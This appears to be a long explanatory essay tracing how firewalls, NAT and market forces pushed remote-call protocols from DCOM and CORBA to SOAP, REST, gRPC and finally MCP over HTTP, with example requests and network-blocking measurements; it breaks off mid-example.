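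Microsoft stated in its bulletin that RPC over TCP or UDP was "not intended to be used in hostile environments such as the Internet". Seven years earlier, it had presented DCOM as a way to connect programs across the web. It recommended "more robust protocols such as RPC over HTTP" for hostile environments. But sending DCOM through the web's ports still let attackers reach the flaw, through port 80 if a server had COM Internet Services switched on, or through ports 80 and 443 with RPC over HTTP. Microsoft advised disabling both in the interim.

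Blaster came almost four years after the first draft of SOAP, so it can't be a reason companies had turned to HTTP. The web had worms too. In 2001, Code Red spread through a similar flaw in Microsoft's web server, on port 80. But Blaster could attack ordinary desktop machines, which had no reason to accept calls from the internet and didn't need to accept any to browse the web. The worm's lasting effect was probably to make the ports harder to reopen. Gibson reports in *Port 135*, a reference page for home users, that many internet providers had begun blocking the port themselves. By then, two companies that wanted to use DCOM across the internet might have needed their providers' consent too.

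### How the web deals with strangers

Fielding (2000), who had helped write the HTTP specification, said in a doctoral dissertation chapter, *Designing the Web Architecture*, that most software rests on the idea that one organisation controls the whole system, or at least that everyone in it shares a goal. DCOM and CORBA's designers largely kept that assumption. On the open internet, a program has to keep working even when it receives more traffic than anyone planned for, or data designed to break it.

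DCOM broke two of the several design rules that follow from this. The first is that a server should not have to remember clients between requests, but a DCOM server kept a timer and a list of references for each client. The second is that a web page cannot keep a record of everyone who links to it, because the record would grow with the page's popularity. DCOM's reference counting required a similar record.

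Fielding also held that organisations must be able to upgrade their software at different times, since nobody can make them all do it together. Henning complains that under CORBA, changing an application's interface generally broke the messages between client and server, so every part had to change at once. DCOM did better, at least in principle, because each new version of an interface received its own unique identifier and a server could offer the old and new versions side by side.

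Fielding advised treating whatever arrives as untrusted, or else requiring authentication first. Authentication uses capacity, so by default the system should stick to safe operations that need no trust, such as fetching a public page, where the server does not know, or need to know, who is asking.

When identity does matter, the web authenticates each side separately. The supplier's server proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a certification authority such as VeriSign confirms with a digital signature that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular host name. Browser makers supply a list of the authorities whose signatures their browsers accept. The client normally needs no certificate. If the supplier wants to know who is calling, it can issue the retailer a name and password, which the ordering program sends with every request over the encrypted connection.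 The server checks them and responds, and doesn't need to store anything about the caller between requests. The retailer can use any operating system, and neither company's administrators have to touch the other's domain. Both companies still rely on the certification authority, but they don't have to set up that relationship themselves.

Web servers also send code to clients, and browser makers had to protect users from it. Java applets ran in a "sandbox", which, as Schneier described it, severely limits what they can do to the computer and to other programs. In the mid-1990s Netscape introduced the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one site reading pages from another. A user could therefore visit a site without deciding whether its owner was honest.

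Microsoft's alternative for downloaded code was ActiveX, built on COM. Internet Explorer checked who had signed an ActiveX component and asked the user whether to accept it. An accepted component could do anything the user could. Components already on the machine were also a danger. Schneier reported that Microsoft had marked the scripts for Office 2000's animated assistant as safe, which let a web page run them automatically and do serious damage.

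The web did not reduce the number of arrangements between companies. If 200 retailers each deal with 40 suppliers, there are 8,000 pairs, and each pair needs its own credentials for anything that isn't public. A name and password are much easier to set up than trust between two Windows domains, but somebody still has to issue them, store them safely and cancel them when the business relationship ends.

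## How did HTTP carry remote calls past firewalls?

By the late 1990s, web servers accepted requests from strangers on a port that firewalls left open, and many servers ran programs to answer those requests. SOAP's designers sent remote calls by the same route. Box gave their guiding principle as "first invent no new technology", so they used HTTP to carry the call and XML, a text format that puts each piece of data between named tags, to hold the arguments.

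### A remote call inside a web request

Box's example is a server that reverses strings. The client sends an HTTP POST, the command a browser uses to submit a form, to `/string_server/Object17`. The request body is a short XML document whose `Envelope` element contains a `Body` element, which contains a `reverse` element with the text "Hello, World". The server replies with 200, HTTP's ordinary code for success, and a similar document whose `reverseResponse` element holds "dlroW ,olleH".

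In the same format, leaving out a line that gives the length, the retailer's stock query would be:

```
POST /warehouses/Leeds HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.supplier.example
Content-Type: text/xml
SOAPMethodName: urn:supplier-example:IStock#getStockLevel

<Envelope>
  <Body>
    <m:getStockLevel xmlns:m='urn:supplier-example:IStock'>
      <item>4471</item>
    </m:getStockLevel>
  </Body>
</Envelope>
```

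The host name and path served as the object reference, and the call passed through firewalls and NAT like any other web request. Each server could interpret the path in its own way. Some treated it as the name of a class and others as the name of a single object in memory, and the client could not tell which.

The query uses about 150 bytes of XML to send a four-digit item number, and the server has to parse all of it. The supplier still could not call the retailer back unless the retailer also ran a web server.

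The `SOAPMethodName` line repeats what is already in the body, and Box explained that it was there for firewalls. The server had to reject any call in which the method name in the header differed from the first element inside `Body`. An administrator could therefore permit `getStockLevel` and refuse every other operation, and the firewall could apply the rule by reading that one line, without parsing any XML. IONA's Wonderwall had offered much the same control for CORBA, but only to companies that bought the product.

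### Firewall-friendly or firewall-evading?

In a white paper on SOAP that Microsoft published on 10 September 1999, Chappell reasoned that nearly all firewalls passed traffic on port 80, so if a distributed object protocol used that port, "firewalls are no longer a problem". COM Internet Services already used port 80, but it worked only with DCOM and Microsoft's web server.

Administrators were less pleased. In *RE: Microsoft invents SOAP*, posted to the Firewall Wizards mailing list in October 1999, Kelly (1999) called the technique an end-run around the firewall's rules. Kelly thought that wrapping a DCOM object in HTTP made it neither more nor less secure than exposing it on its own port. Kelly saw only one use for the technique, which was to reach people on networks you don't control, whose firewalls might block the object's usual port. The supplier and its 200 retailers are in that position.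 In the same discussion, Scott (1999), writing from the retailer Best Buy, asked why anyone would let outsiders call such an object directly. Scott preferred to put a web page's code in front of it to check the input, and to keep the application server in a separate protected zone.

Chappell conceded part of this in December in *Cleaning Up Internet Access with SOAP*, a column in the trade magazine ESJ. He wrote that slipping silently through firewalls appealed to developers, but that administrators had reasons for blocking these protocols and would not enjoy seeing their choices circumvented.

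The best-known attack on SOAP came from Schneier in June 2000, in response to a later Microsoft article that made Chappell's case and added that asking clients to reconfigure their own firewalls was "just not practical". He paraphrased its argument as SOAP letting vendors hide commands as HTTP "so the firewall won't notice". Because HTTP, XML and SOAP required no security, he also expected each company to add its own and get it wrong in its own way. At a 2002 conference he joked that SOAP was firewall-friendly "like a bullet is skull-friendly", according to *Friendly firewalls*, which the technology writer Jon Udell wrote at the time.

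Chappell wrote of applications that firewalls blocked unintentionally, while Schneier took the block to be deliberate. Both can be true under default deny, because the firewall blocks every protocol the administrator hasn't allowed, including those the administrator considers dangerous and those the administrator has never heard of.

### Filtering on the method header

SOAP's defenders had an answer to Schneier that was already in the Microsoft article he quoted. Administrators could still block SOAP by filtering on the headers that marked a request as SOAP. This worked only if the headers were stable and accurate.

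The HTTP headers that identified SOAP calls to a firewall were not stable. Chappell's example of September 1999 had no `SOAPMethodName` header, and he advised administrators to filter on a special content type, `text/xml-SOAP`. Box's requests used the general type `text/xml`, which any XML document could have. SOAP 1.1, which W3C published in May 2000, kept the general type and replaced `SOAPMethodName` with a header called `SOAPAction`. Clients had to send it, and firewalls could filter on it, but its value could be any identifier, an empty string or nothing. SOAP 1.1 also dropped the rule that the header must match the body.

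In May 2001 a W3C working group was arguing over what to do with the header. Mark Nottingham, then at the web-delivery company Akamai, asked the people it was meant for. *SOAP/XML Protocol and filtering, etc.* (Nottingham, 2001) put three options to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, and then to the Firewall Wizards mailing list. The group could allow any value in the header, require the value to match the body, or drop the header and give each service its own URL.

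Royds (2001), replying under the same title, explained that firewalls of the time, such as Raptor and Sidewinder, read HTTP headers closely and rejected malformed ones, but could not normally parse the XML in the body. The header was all they could check, and it helped only if it had to agree with the body. If the header could contain anything, administrators would have to block SOAP altogether to stay secure.

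Dawes (2001) described the attack that worried Royds. A caller writes a permitted operation in the header and a forbidden one in the body, the firewall passes the request based on the header, and the server runs whatever is in the body. Fisk (2001), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, stated the general principle that a filter has to interpret traffic as the receiver will, so a header that the receiver ignores is worthless for filtering. Kletnieks (2001), a systems analyst at Virginia Tech, objected that an attacker could label a malicious packet harmless, and feared that administrators would install a "SOAP firewall" and stop worrying.

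Box's original rule meets this objection, because a server that compares header and body will reject the forged request. But the firewall's protection then depends on the software it was installed to protect. The comparison was also awkward to program. Lawrence (2001), whose company had built an early version of SOAP into its products, called the possible conflict between header and body "a major pain". The two expressed the same name differently, so a program could not simply compare them as text.

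Servers also differed in whether they chose the operation from the `SOAPAction` header or from the body of the message. Strahl, a developer who wrote about Microsoft's tools, posted an error showing that Microsoft's server used the header, which had been left blank. *SOAPAction header*, a 2004 message to the mailing list of a group testing a new protocol, describes software that chose the operation from the first element of the body, as the protocol required. Microsoft's framework still reported a problem if the header was missing. A firewall rule based on `SOAPAction` would therefore have worked for Strahl's server but not for the group's.

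Royds thought that firewalls could check the header, but none of these people described a network where one did. Udell (2002) looked back at the promise that firewalls would filter on it and wrote that "things didn't turn out quite that way". He found no consensus among firewall or XML experts on the header's role in security. He thought a company that wanted control would have to list every operation it offered to outsiders and enforce that list itself.

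W3C's own drafts had also been moving away from the `SOAPAction` header. *Default binding of SOAP onto HTTP*, a text proposed for SOAP 1.2 in July 2001, told clients not to send it and barred servers from requiring it. W3C's 2007 primer for SOAP 1.2 has no `SOAPAction` in its HTTP examples. But SOAP 1.2 has its own content type, `application/soap+xml`, so an administrator could again identify SOAP traffic and block all of it.

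Even if everyone had agreed on the header, encryption would have hidden it from firewalls. With encrypted HTTP, the client and server set up a secure connection before they exchange any HTTP, so a firewall between them can read the addresses and the port, 443, but not the path, headers or body. Chappell had listed encryption among SOAP's advantages, and a retailer would have good reason to encrypt a stock query that reveals its buying plans.

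The supplier could work around this because it holds the private key for its own certificate. It can decrypt incoming calls on a machine at the edge of its network, inspect them there and pass them inward. The retailer has no such key for the servers its programs call, so to read outgoing calls it would have to install its own certification authority's certificate on every machine it owns and impersonate each outside server.

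### May a new service use port 80?

The IETF addressed the wider question in February 2002 with *On the use of HTTP as a Substrate* (Moore, 2002). Moore accepted that firewalls and NAT gave designers a strong incentive to build on HTTP, since any other new protocol needed permission, or even a software upgrade, to get through. He did not oppose this, and much of his advice was about how to do it well. But he argued that new protocols should not try to get around users' firewall policies, "particularly by masquerading as existing protocols", and that a substantially new service should have its own port.

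Moore considered a service new if it used different data from the website on the same machine, or if there was good reason to run it as separate code or to distinguish its traffic, for instance at a firewall. The supplier's stock service passes all three tests, so on Moore's advice it would have needed its own port, and each retailer with a strict firewall would have needed a new outbound rule. A single port would still have been far easier to admit than DCOM's thousands, but the supplier would again have needed the cooperation of administrators at 200 other companies. SOAP's main attraction was that it didn't require this cooperation.

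Moore's argument presumed that a site which blocks unknown protocols has made "a conscious policy decision". Developers had described things differently a few months earlier in a Slashdot discussion, *Web Services*, which began when visibleman asked whether remote calls would be safer on their own port. One commenter complained that corporate firewall teams would never discuss anything beyond ports 80 and 443, so "everything and anything" would end up there. Another described a company that had outsourced its firewall, where each change meant a week's wait and an hourly fee. A third had been refused an outgoing port and had been running an encrypted tunnel through port 80 for two months without anyone noticing. These are anonymous anecdotes from people with a grievance, and one reply accused them of avoiding security, but they suggest that not every closed port reflected a decision about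 the protocol it blocked.

Twenty years later the IETF replaced Moore's advice with a document by Mark Nottingham, who had once asked firewall administrators about SOAP. *Building Protocols with HTTP* (Nottingham, 2022) allows applications to use ports 80 and 443, and lists the ability to get through firewalls as an ordinary reason for building on HTTP. It warns about using other ports, because some networks block them and because a separate port lets observers distinguish the application's traffic. Moore had counted distinguishable traffic as a benefit to administrators, while Nottingham treats it as a privacy risk. Both are right, because anyone who can watch the network can use the distinction to protect its users or to spy on them.

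Nottingham says little against Moore except that the use of HTTP had changed considerably. By 2022 the question was probably settled, since HTTP services sharing the standard ports were widespread. *443 is Enough* (Trammell, 2026), a draft from a Google engineer that the IETF has not adopted, would go further and discourage any new port assignments for HTTP services. Its test is whether `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending HTTP requests, can get valid responses from the service. If it can, the service is just HTTP and needs no port of its own.

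### From ports to content

Once stock queries, web pages and tunnels all used the same two ports, firewalls could not separate them by port, and software that reads requests had to do the checking. Willson (2001) had expected this during the argument over the header. Willson saw a firewall as only a first layer of defence and thought each application server needed a proxy in front of it to parse every transaction and discard whatever the policy did not allow.

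Companies now commonly use two kinds of product for this. A web application firewall looks for signs of attack in HTTP requests, such as database commands typed into a form field. An API gateway handles calls from programs. When the retailer's query arrives, the supplier's gateway decrypts it, checks the retailer's credentials, checks that this caller may use the operation, perhaps enforces a limit on calls per minute, and forwards the request to 10.0.0.12 on whatever port the stock program uses. Wonderwall did several of these jobs for CORBA in 1999, but with an API gateway the retailer needs no special software and no new firewall rule.

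Neither product takes account of what a request means to the business. If the retailer's credentials let it see stock levels, and the stock program returns another customer's prices with them by mistake, the gateway may well forward the whole response.

According to Trammell, firewalls at the edge of the network also increasingly examine the content and behaviour of traffic on ports 80 and 443, so these ports offer the best chance of getting through but no guarantee. Firewalls can filter encrypted connections by the host name the client gives while setting up the encryption. The retailer can therefore permit `stock.supplier.example` and refuse other hosts without decrypting anything, though its firewall still can't distinguish a stock query from an order.

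### Plain HTTP and gRPC

SOAP used very little of HTTP. Almost every call was a POST, and a supplier could put its whole service at one URL, with the operation and the item number inside the XML. W3C's primer for SOAP 1.2 discouraged this for calls that only fetch information, and recommended GET, the command a browser uses to fetch a page, with the item named in the URL.

Developers who followed that advice had less and less use for the XML envelope. In the style known as REST, a name Fielding coined in his dissertation for the web's own design, the retailer's query might be a single line:

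`GET /warehouses/leeds/items/4471`

The reply is usually a short piece of JSON, a simpler text format than XML. An order for 312 units would be a POST to a different path. Nottingham tells designers that a GET should not change anything significant, because software sometimes repeats GET requests that fail.

This did more for filtering than `SOAPAction` had. The server uses the command and the path to decide what to do, so a gateway that checks them reads what the server will act on, which was Fisk's condition. The supplier can let a new customer send GET requests under `/warehouses/` and refuse everything else. The benefit disappears if a service sends every operation as a POST to one URL, whatever its designers call the style. For such cases Nottingham advises, much as Box did, that a header is a suitable place for information that intermediaries need without parsing the body. MCP now has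 its own method headers.

Udell observed in 2013 that the industry had once imagined web services would communicate through SOAP, but most of them used REST. He added that Schneier's joke would have been just as true of REST. A plain HTTP call goes through port 443 as easily as a SOAP call, and a carelessly built service behind it is just as exposed.

RPC came back in 2015, when Google released gRPC. A programmer lists the operations and their argument types in a file, and a tool generates the stubs for both machines, much as in Birrell and Nelson's 1984 system. Each call is an HTTP POST whose path gives the service and the operation, such as `/supplier.Stock/GetStockLevel`, and the arguments are sent in a compact binary format.

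gRPC runs on HTTP/2, a revision of HTTP that lets many exchanges share one connection and that, as Trammell notes, its designers explicitly meant for more than browsers. The supplier can keep a response open and go on sending messages in it. The retailer can therefore hear that item 4471 has fallen below 50 units without accepting any connection from outside, which neither DCOM nor standard IIOP allowed in the 1990s.

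Plain HTTP still crosses other organisations' networks more easily than gRPC. gRPC sends the final status of a call after the body, in fields that some proxies drop, and browsers do not give a page's scripts enough control over HTTP/2 to make gRPC calls without a translating proxy. Many companies therefore use gRPC between their own servers and offer plain HTTP to everyone else, much as companies in 1999 used DCOM or CORBA inside the server farm and HTTP at its edge.

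## How much of the defeat was the firewalls' doing?

Henning did not think firewalls were the main reason for CORBA's decline. Course notes from the University of Colorado, by a lecturer who had some involvement in CORBA's early stages, list six problem areas, and firewalls are not among them. But Debnath Mukherjee, commenting under Henning's article, thought CORBA failed mainly because it ignored the web and needed extra ports.

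### OMG's committees

Henning traced CORBA's decline to how OMG made standards. Members voted to request a specification, companies submitted drafts, and members voted again on which draft to adopt. Anyone who joined could vote, and Henning thought many voters barely understood the technology. When several drafts arrived, members often asked the companies to merge them instead of choosing one, so the standard included everybody's features. OMG also did not require a working implementation, and it sometimes published specifications that nobody could fully implement.

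CORBA was hard to program. Its object adapter, which connects a program's objects to incoming requests, took more than 200 lines of interface definitions, and Henning estimated that about 30 would be enough. OMG meant to hide the contents of object references, so a client could not write one itself and normally had to get it from a separate naming service, which could also fail.

Henning called two missing features, security and versioning, "showstoppers" for e-commerce, and wrote that many potential customers rejected CORBA for these reasons alone. Without versioning, an upgrade to the supplier's stock program could force all 200 retailers to upgrade on the same day. Henning counted the need to open a firewall port for each service as a security problem. So even in Henning's account, CORBA lost customers partly because of firewalls, and the committees contributed by failing to fix the problem.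 Henning also accepted that port 80 was a major factor in SOAP's rise, but thought it naive to send everything through one port.

Henning had once built CORBA products, but by 2006 he was chief scientist of ZeroC, which made a competing product called Ice. When a reader asked in the comments at ACM Queue whether to use CORBA in new designs, Henning replied that it was essentially dead for new work and recommended Ice. Box also had a stake, as one of SOAP's designers. A commenter, Ivaylo Baylov, called Henning's article tendentious and posted four lines of code that find a CORBA object and call it. The code is simple, but it includes the port number 12121, which a firewall would have had to let through.

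### Microsoft, licences and the crash

The market explanation is persuasive because a company that calls another company's program cannot choose what the other company runs. Microsoft never adopted CORBA, and DCOM was in practice limited to Windows because Software AG's port to Unix never caught on. A supplier that offered its stock service through CORBA could not count on its Windows customers having the software to use it, and one that chose DCOM shut out customers on Unix. Both groups already had software for HTTP.

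CORBA was also expensive. Henning reported that commercial products cost several thousand dollars per developer, often plus a royalty on every installed copy. If one programmer at each of 200 retailers needed a $3,000 licence, the retailers would pay $600,000 in total before anyone could look up a stock level. But DCOM came with Windows, so price cannot explain its failure.

The dot-com crash drove many software companies out of business and reduced the number of commercial CORBA products, but it came too late to have started CORBA's decline. Henning dated the crash to early 2002 in his original article and early 2001 in a reprint, and either date is after interest in CORBA peaked, which the Colorado notes put at about 1999. Henning also wrote that several vendors had already dropped or played down their CORBA products before the crash.

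Market support also makes it harder to tell why SOAP succeeded. SOAP used port 80, but by May 2000 Microsoft and IBM also backed the same SOAP specification, and neither CORBA nor DCOM ever had both companies' support. Either advantage alone might have been enough to beat CORBA.

### Comparing five protocols

| | Designer | Needs ports the web does not use | Between companies | Inside one company |
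|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCOM | Microsoft | yes | rare | common on Windows, then declined |
| CORBA | OMG's members | yes | rare | common, then a niche |
| SOAP | Microsoft and partners, then W3C | no | common, then declined | common, then declined |
| REST | no single designer | no | common | common |
| gRPC | Google | no | less common | common |

Neither OMG's committees nor dependence on Windows can explain why both CORBA and DCOM failed between companies, since a single company designed DCOM and CORBA ran on many systems. Standards bodies do not always ruin a protocol, either. The IETF, which also works by consensus, published the specification of HTTP/1.0. By then the web had been using HTTP for about six years, so the IETF was describing existing practice, as Henning thought standards bodies should.

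CORBA and DCOM both needed ports that firewalls blocked. Both also relied on references to remote objects, and neither had a practical way to identify a caller from another company. Greg Wdowiak, another commenter, blamed the remote objects. He agreed with Waldo and colleagues that a protocol cannot hide the network, and argued that companies should exchange loosely structured documents, so that adding an email address to a customer record does not mean rebuilding every client. SOAP and REST differ from CORBA and DCOM in this respect as well as in their ports, so the table cannot separate the effect of the ports from that of the objects.

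COM Internet Services and the HTTP wrappers for CORBA look like a better test, because they were meant to remove the port problem and change nothing else. If ports had been the whole problem, these products should have rescued both protocols, but they rescued neither. However, they removed less of the problem than they appeared to, because each still needed changes at the retailer's end, and the supplier depended on an administrator there to make them. To use SOAP, the retailer needed only a program that could send text over HTTP, which its own programmers could write.

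This suggests the real obstacle was having to ask the other company's administrators for help. The most common request was for a firewall rule, but asking for a shared account or a new proxy setting caused the same delay.

### Decline inside companies

If firewalls were the problem, CORBA and DCOM should have lasted longer inside companies, where there was often no firewall between the machines. They did. By 2006, most of the remaining CORBA programs ran on company networks. In 2013 Johnny Willemsen reported in the comments that OMG had standardised an easier way to use CORBA from C++ and added compression. DCOM still exists too, although Communications of the ACM's *What Ever Happened to…and Other Tech History*, a software architect's retrospective, estimates that only hard-core Windows developers use it now.

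But CORBA and DCOM also lost ground inside companies, and firewalls do not explain that. Many companies moved to Enterprise JavaBeans (EJB), a framework for the server side of Java applications, which Henning considered much simpler to program than CORBA, though less flexible. EJB ran in the same server rooms as CORBA, where ports hardly mattered. Its first versions used CORBA underneath, so these companies still ran CORBA but stopped programming it directly. That fits Henning's complaint about CORBA's interfaces better than an explanation based on firewalls.

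Simplicity may not be the whole answer either. The retrospective describes EJB as more complicated than developers had expected, and one commenter under Henning's article could not understand how EJB's first version had displaced a technology that worked and performed well. Firewalls may also have hurt CORBA and DCOM indirectly, since a company that already needed HTTP for outside callers might have preferred to use it internally too, instead of maintaining two systems. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

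### SOAP's decline and gRPC's success

SOAP could reach other companies from the start, but REST with JSON still replaced it about a decade later as the usual way to build web services. Firewalls did not affect this change because both used the same ports. Henning predicted in 2006 that web services would repeat CORBA's history, since their standards came from a similar process, with similar infighting and surplus features. SOAP did decline, but only after years of common use between companies, which CORBA never achieved. Getting through firewalls made that use possible, and SOAP probably declined because its XML and growing set of standards were hard to work with.

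gRPC's success counts against a broader explanation, that remote procedure calls were a bad idea in the first place. gRPC is a remote procedure call system much like the one from 1984, and it has spread widely inside companies. But it left out much of what made CORBA and DCOM difficult. A gRPC client names a service and an operation, and does not hold a reference to a remote object, so the server has no references to count. gRPC also numbers each field in a message, and a program skips numbers it does not recognise, so the supplier can add a field to its reply without breaking older clients. And Google released it as working software, without first collecting features from competing vendors.

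gRPC also runs on port 443, but it has been less successful than plain HTTP for connections between companies. It has trouble with some proxies and with browsers, and although these obstacles are much smaller than DCOM's port range, they are apparently enough to make many companies choose plain HTTP for outside callers.

### How often do networks block other traffic?

There seem to be no measurements of how many company firewalls would have stopped a CORBA call in 1999, but later studies of other protocols give a rough idea.

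*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of 142 networks in 24 countries between September 2010 and April 2011. Volunteers and the researchers ran a program that connected to a server on ports 80, 443 and 34343, the last of which had no registered use. Seven networks, or 5%, let nothing through on port 34343. At that rate, about 10 of the supplier's 200 retailers could not have called a service on an unusual port. The rate for companies may well have been higher, since the volunteers came mainly from the IETF and research projects, and only 17 of the networks belonged to businesses.

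Port 80 was open on all 142 networks, but equipment also interfered most with traffic on that port. When the researchers added an unfamiliar option to the packet that opens a connection, equipment along the way removed the option on 20 of 142 networks on port 80, 9 on port 443 and 6 of 135 on port 34343. On seven networks, what appeared to be web proxies could not handle the test data on port 80 because it was not a proper HTTP request. COM Internet Services, which switched to DCOM's own messages after an HTTP opening, would probably have had the same trouble. Port 80 was reliable only for real HTTP, which SOAP used.

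QUIC, which Google designed to carry web traffic over UDP, had to cross the same kinds of equipment. HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs on it. Langley et al. (2017), at Google, reported that 4.4% of the video clients that tried QUIC in November 2016 could not use it, and that another 0.3% were on networks that seemed to slow it down. Many of the failures were in corporate networks, probably behind firewalls. The IETF's guidance for QUIC applications cites studies in which 3% to 5% of networks blocked all UDP. In a September 2025 discussion on an IETF mailing list, Matt Joras of Meta said that QUIC was definitely blocked in a low single-digit percentage of connection attempts.

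QUIC spread despite a failure rate close to the one Honda and colleagues found for an unusual port, because a browser that fails to connect over QUIC tries TCP, and the user gets a slightly slower page. A CORBA client whose port was closed normally had no other way to make the call. The failures were also concentrated in company networks, CORBA's main market.

Google's experience with QUIC also helps explain why firewall vendors showed little interest in CORBA. In October 2016 Google changed a single bit in the unencrypted part of QUIC's packets. One brand of firewall had been blocking QUIC completely, which let clients fall back to TCP. After the change, the firewall let the first packets through and dropped the rest, so the fallback failed too. Google undid the change and contacted the vendor, which sent its customers a fix over the following month. Langley and the team concluded that a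 new protocol has to get through existing equipment before it can spread, but vendors update the equipment only after the protocol has spread. Google could start spreading QUIC because it ran YouTube and the Chrome browser, while OMG had no comparable traffic or browser.

Blocking still explains only a small part of how slowly QUIC has spread. Joras reported that nearly 90% of Meta's HTTP traffic used HTTP/3, while the measured share across the wider web had stayed around 30% for several years. Joras guessed that most sites had not switched because switching takes effort and the gains are hard to see. On the same list, Yaroslav (2025) named several causes, including site owners who saw no reason to change a working site, guest Wi-Fi networks that allow little beyond web traffic, and companies that inspect their staff's encrypted traffic. Under such inspection, the main browsers deliberately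 fall back to TCP.

More recent figures from Firefox, which has about 200 million monthly users, are consistent with Joras. Mansfeld and Inden (2026), in *A Browser's Perspective*, found that HTTP/3 carried about 17% of page loads on desktop. In a test version of the browser, 58% of connections were to sites that did not offer HTTP/3. Interference short of blocking was much more common than blocking. On about 38% of QUIC connections, equipment along the route removed the marks that routers use to signal congestion, while packets carrying the marks disappeared on about 2%.

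All these measurements cover connections from a client out to a public server. Connections in the other direction, which DCOM and CORBA needed for callbacks, usually fail when the client is behind NAT, because its router drops packets that do not match a recent outgoing connection. *Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (Trautwein, Ihle and colleagues, 2026) studies a way around this called hole punching, using 4.4 million attempts from December 2022. Two machines behind NAT each connect out to a third machine, exchange addresses through it, and then try to connect directly to each other at almost the same moment. Each router then treats the other machine's packets as replies.

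Hole punching was attempted in about 71% of recorded cases and succeeded in about 70% of those, so it produced a direct connection roughly half the time. In most of the other 29%, the client had no usable public address to offer. Trautwein and colleagues noted that their method missed machines behind the strictest firewalls, so the success rate on company networks would probably be lower.

### With the firewalls open

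If every firewall in 1999 had let CORBA and DCOM through, the supplier could have offered its stock service to any retailer with the right software. Some large trading partners would probably have used it. But the supplier would still have had no good way to identify callers from 200 other companies, CORBA's interfaces would have been just as hard to program, and Microsoft and the CORBA vendors would still have been selling incompatible systems.

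Suppose instead that CORBA had been free, simple and easy to upgrade, but had still needed its own port. If the later measurements are a fair guide, most retailers could have made ordinary calls to a supplier that opened one fixed port. A minority would have needed a new firewall rule, and callbacks would have failed for nearly everyone. A company with a few important partners could have accepted these limits, but one with hundreds would have had good reason to prefer HTTP.

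Firewalls explain much of why the protocols that succeeded between companies ran over HTTP, and why clients came to poll servers instead of receiving callbacks. They do not explain why CORBA declined inside companies or why REST replaced SOAP. They explain only part of the need for a common administrator, because a supplier that opens its port to everyone must still decide which callers to trust.

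## Why did the protocols for AI tools and agents settle on HTTP?

When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, many of its users didn't need a network. The original specification described two ways to connect an AI application to an MCP server, and recommended that applications support the local one, called stdio, whenever possible. With stdio, the application starts the server as a process on the user's own machine, writes each request as a line of text, and reads the replies the same way, so nobody has to open a port and NAT doesn't matter.

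Stdio suits a tool that reads the user's own files, but it would require the supplier to get its program and every update onto the machines of 200 retailers. The specification used HTTP for servers on other machines.

### HTTP with an open stream

The client first sent a GET request, and the server kept its response open indefinitely using Server-Sent Events (SSE), a web standard that lets a server keep adding messages to an unfinished response. The server's first message contained a second address, where the client sent its requests as POSTs. The server sent its answers back on the open stream.

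The client opened both connections, so its firewall only had to allow outgoing web traffic. The server could also send its own requests over the stream, which meant callbacks needed no incoming connection.

Problems arose when a company ran several copies of its server behind a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among them. In an example from the MCP Dev Summit slides (2026), the GET reaches the first copy, which keeps a record of the client in memory. The POST reaches the second copy, which has no such record and returns a 404 error. Administrators could configure the balancer to send each client to the same copy every time, known as sticky sessions. Even then, the server had to hold a connection open for every client, and a client that lost its connection could not resume where it had left off.

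### Streamable HTTP

The replacement came four months after MCP's launch. *Replace HTTP+SSE with new "Streamable HTTP" transport* (jspahrsummers, 2025) proposed a single address to which the client would send each message as a POST. The server would answer with either one JSON document or a stream that ended with the result. Servers could assign session IDs to keep track of clients, but a server that only ran tools didn't have to. The main argument for the proposal was that it was "just HTTP", so existing web servers and intermediaries could handle it.

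The obvious alternative was WebSocket, which turns a web connection into a two-way channel. It uses the same ports as HTTP, so the choice did not depend on getting through the firewall. jspahrsummers objected that a client would have to set up a WebSocket just to make one simple call, and that browser scripts can't attach headers, such as those carrying credentials, to a WebSocket. CaliViking, a commenter, replied that a lasting connection reduces overhead when a client makes many calls, and that the header problem had standard workarounds.

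Both points about overhead are correct, so the answer depends on how many calls a client makes. Later figures from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, support jspahrsummers. *Connecting Context* (Smith, 2026) reported that tool calls made up about 1% of the traffic to the company's MCP server, and that only about 2% of client sessions included more than one tool call. Other servers may see heavier use, but on this one a permanent connection for each client would have been idle nearly all the time.

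Streamable HTTP had its own problems once some companies were handling millions of requests a day. Google, which ran MCP servers across its cloud, wrote that it had "hit a hard wall". Model Context Protocol's *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (2025), a post by the project's transport working group, attributes most of the problems to session IDs. The load balancer still had to send each client to the copy of the server that held its session, so adding more copies did not relieve the busy ones. Developers of simple tools had to run extra storage to track sessions. Gateways also had to parse the whole JSON body of each request before routing it.

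### One stock query before and after July 2026

Suppose the retailer's AI agent calls `getStockLevel` on the supplier's MCP server. MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format that gives the name of an operation, its arguments and a number for matching the reply to the request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), the rules in force until July 2026, the agent's software first had to introduce itself. Leaving out a line that lists the reply formats it accepts, the request would be:

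```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.supplier.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":1,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"initialize",
 "params":{"protocolVersion":"2025-11-25","capabilities":{},
  "clientInfo":{"name":"retail-agent","version":"1.0"}}}
```

If the supplier's server used sessions, its reply included an ID in a header. The client sent a second POST to confirm that it was ready, and only then could it ask for the stock level:

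```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.supplier.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-11-25
MCP-Session-Id: c52e7d10-94ab-4e6f
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":2,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"getStockLevel","arguments":{"item":"4471"}}}
```

If the supplier ran three copies of the server, each with its own memory, and the balancer ignored sessions, this request had about a one-in-three chance of reaching the copy that had issued the ID. Any other copy would reject it with a 404, and the client would have to start again with a new introduction, which might fail in the same way.

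The revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July 2026 removed the introduction and the session. The whole exchange is now one request and its reply:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: stock.supplier.example
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: getStockLevel
Content-Type: application/json

{"id":1,"jsonrpc":"2.0","method":"tools/call",
 "params":{"name":"getStockLevel","arguments":{"item":"4471"},
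  "_meta":{
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
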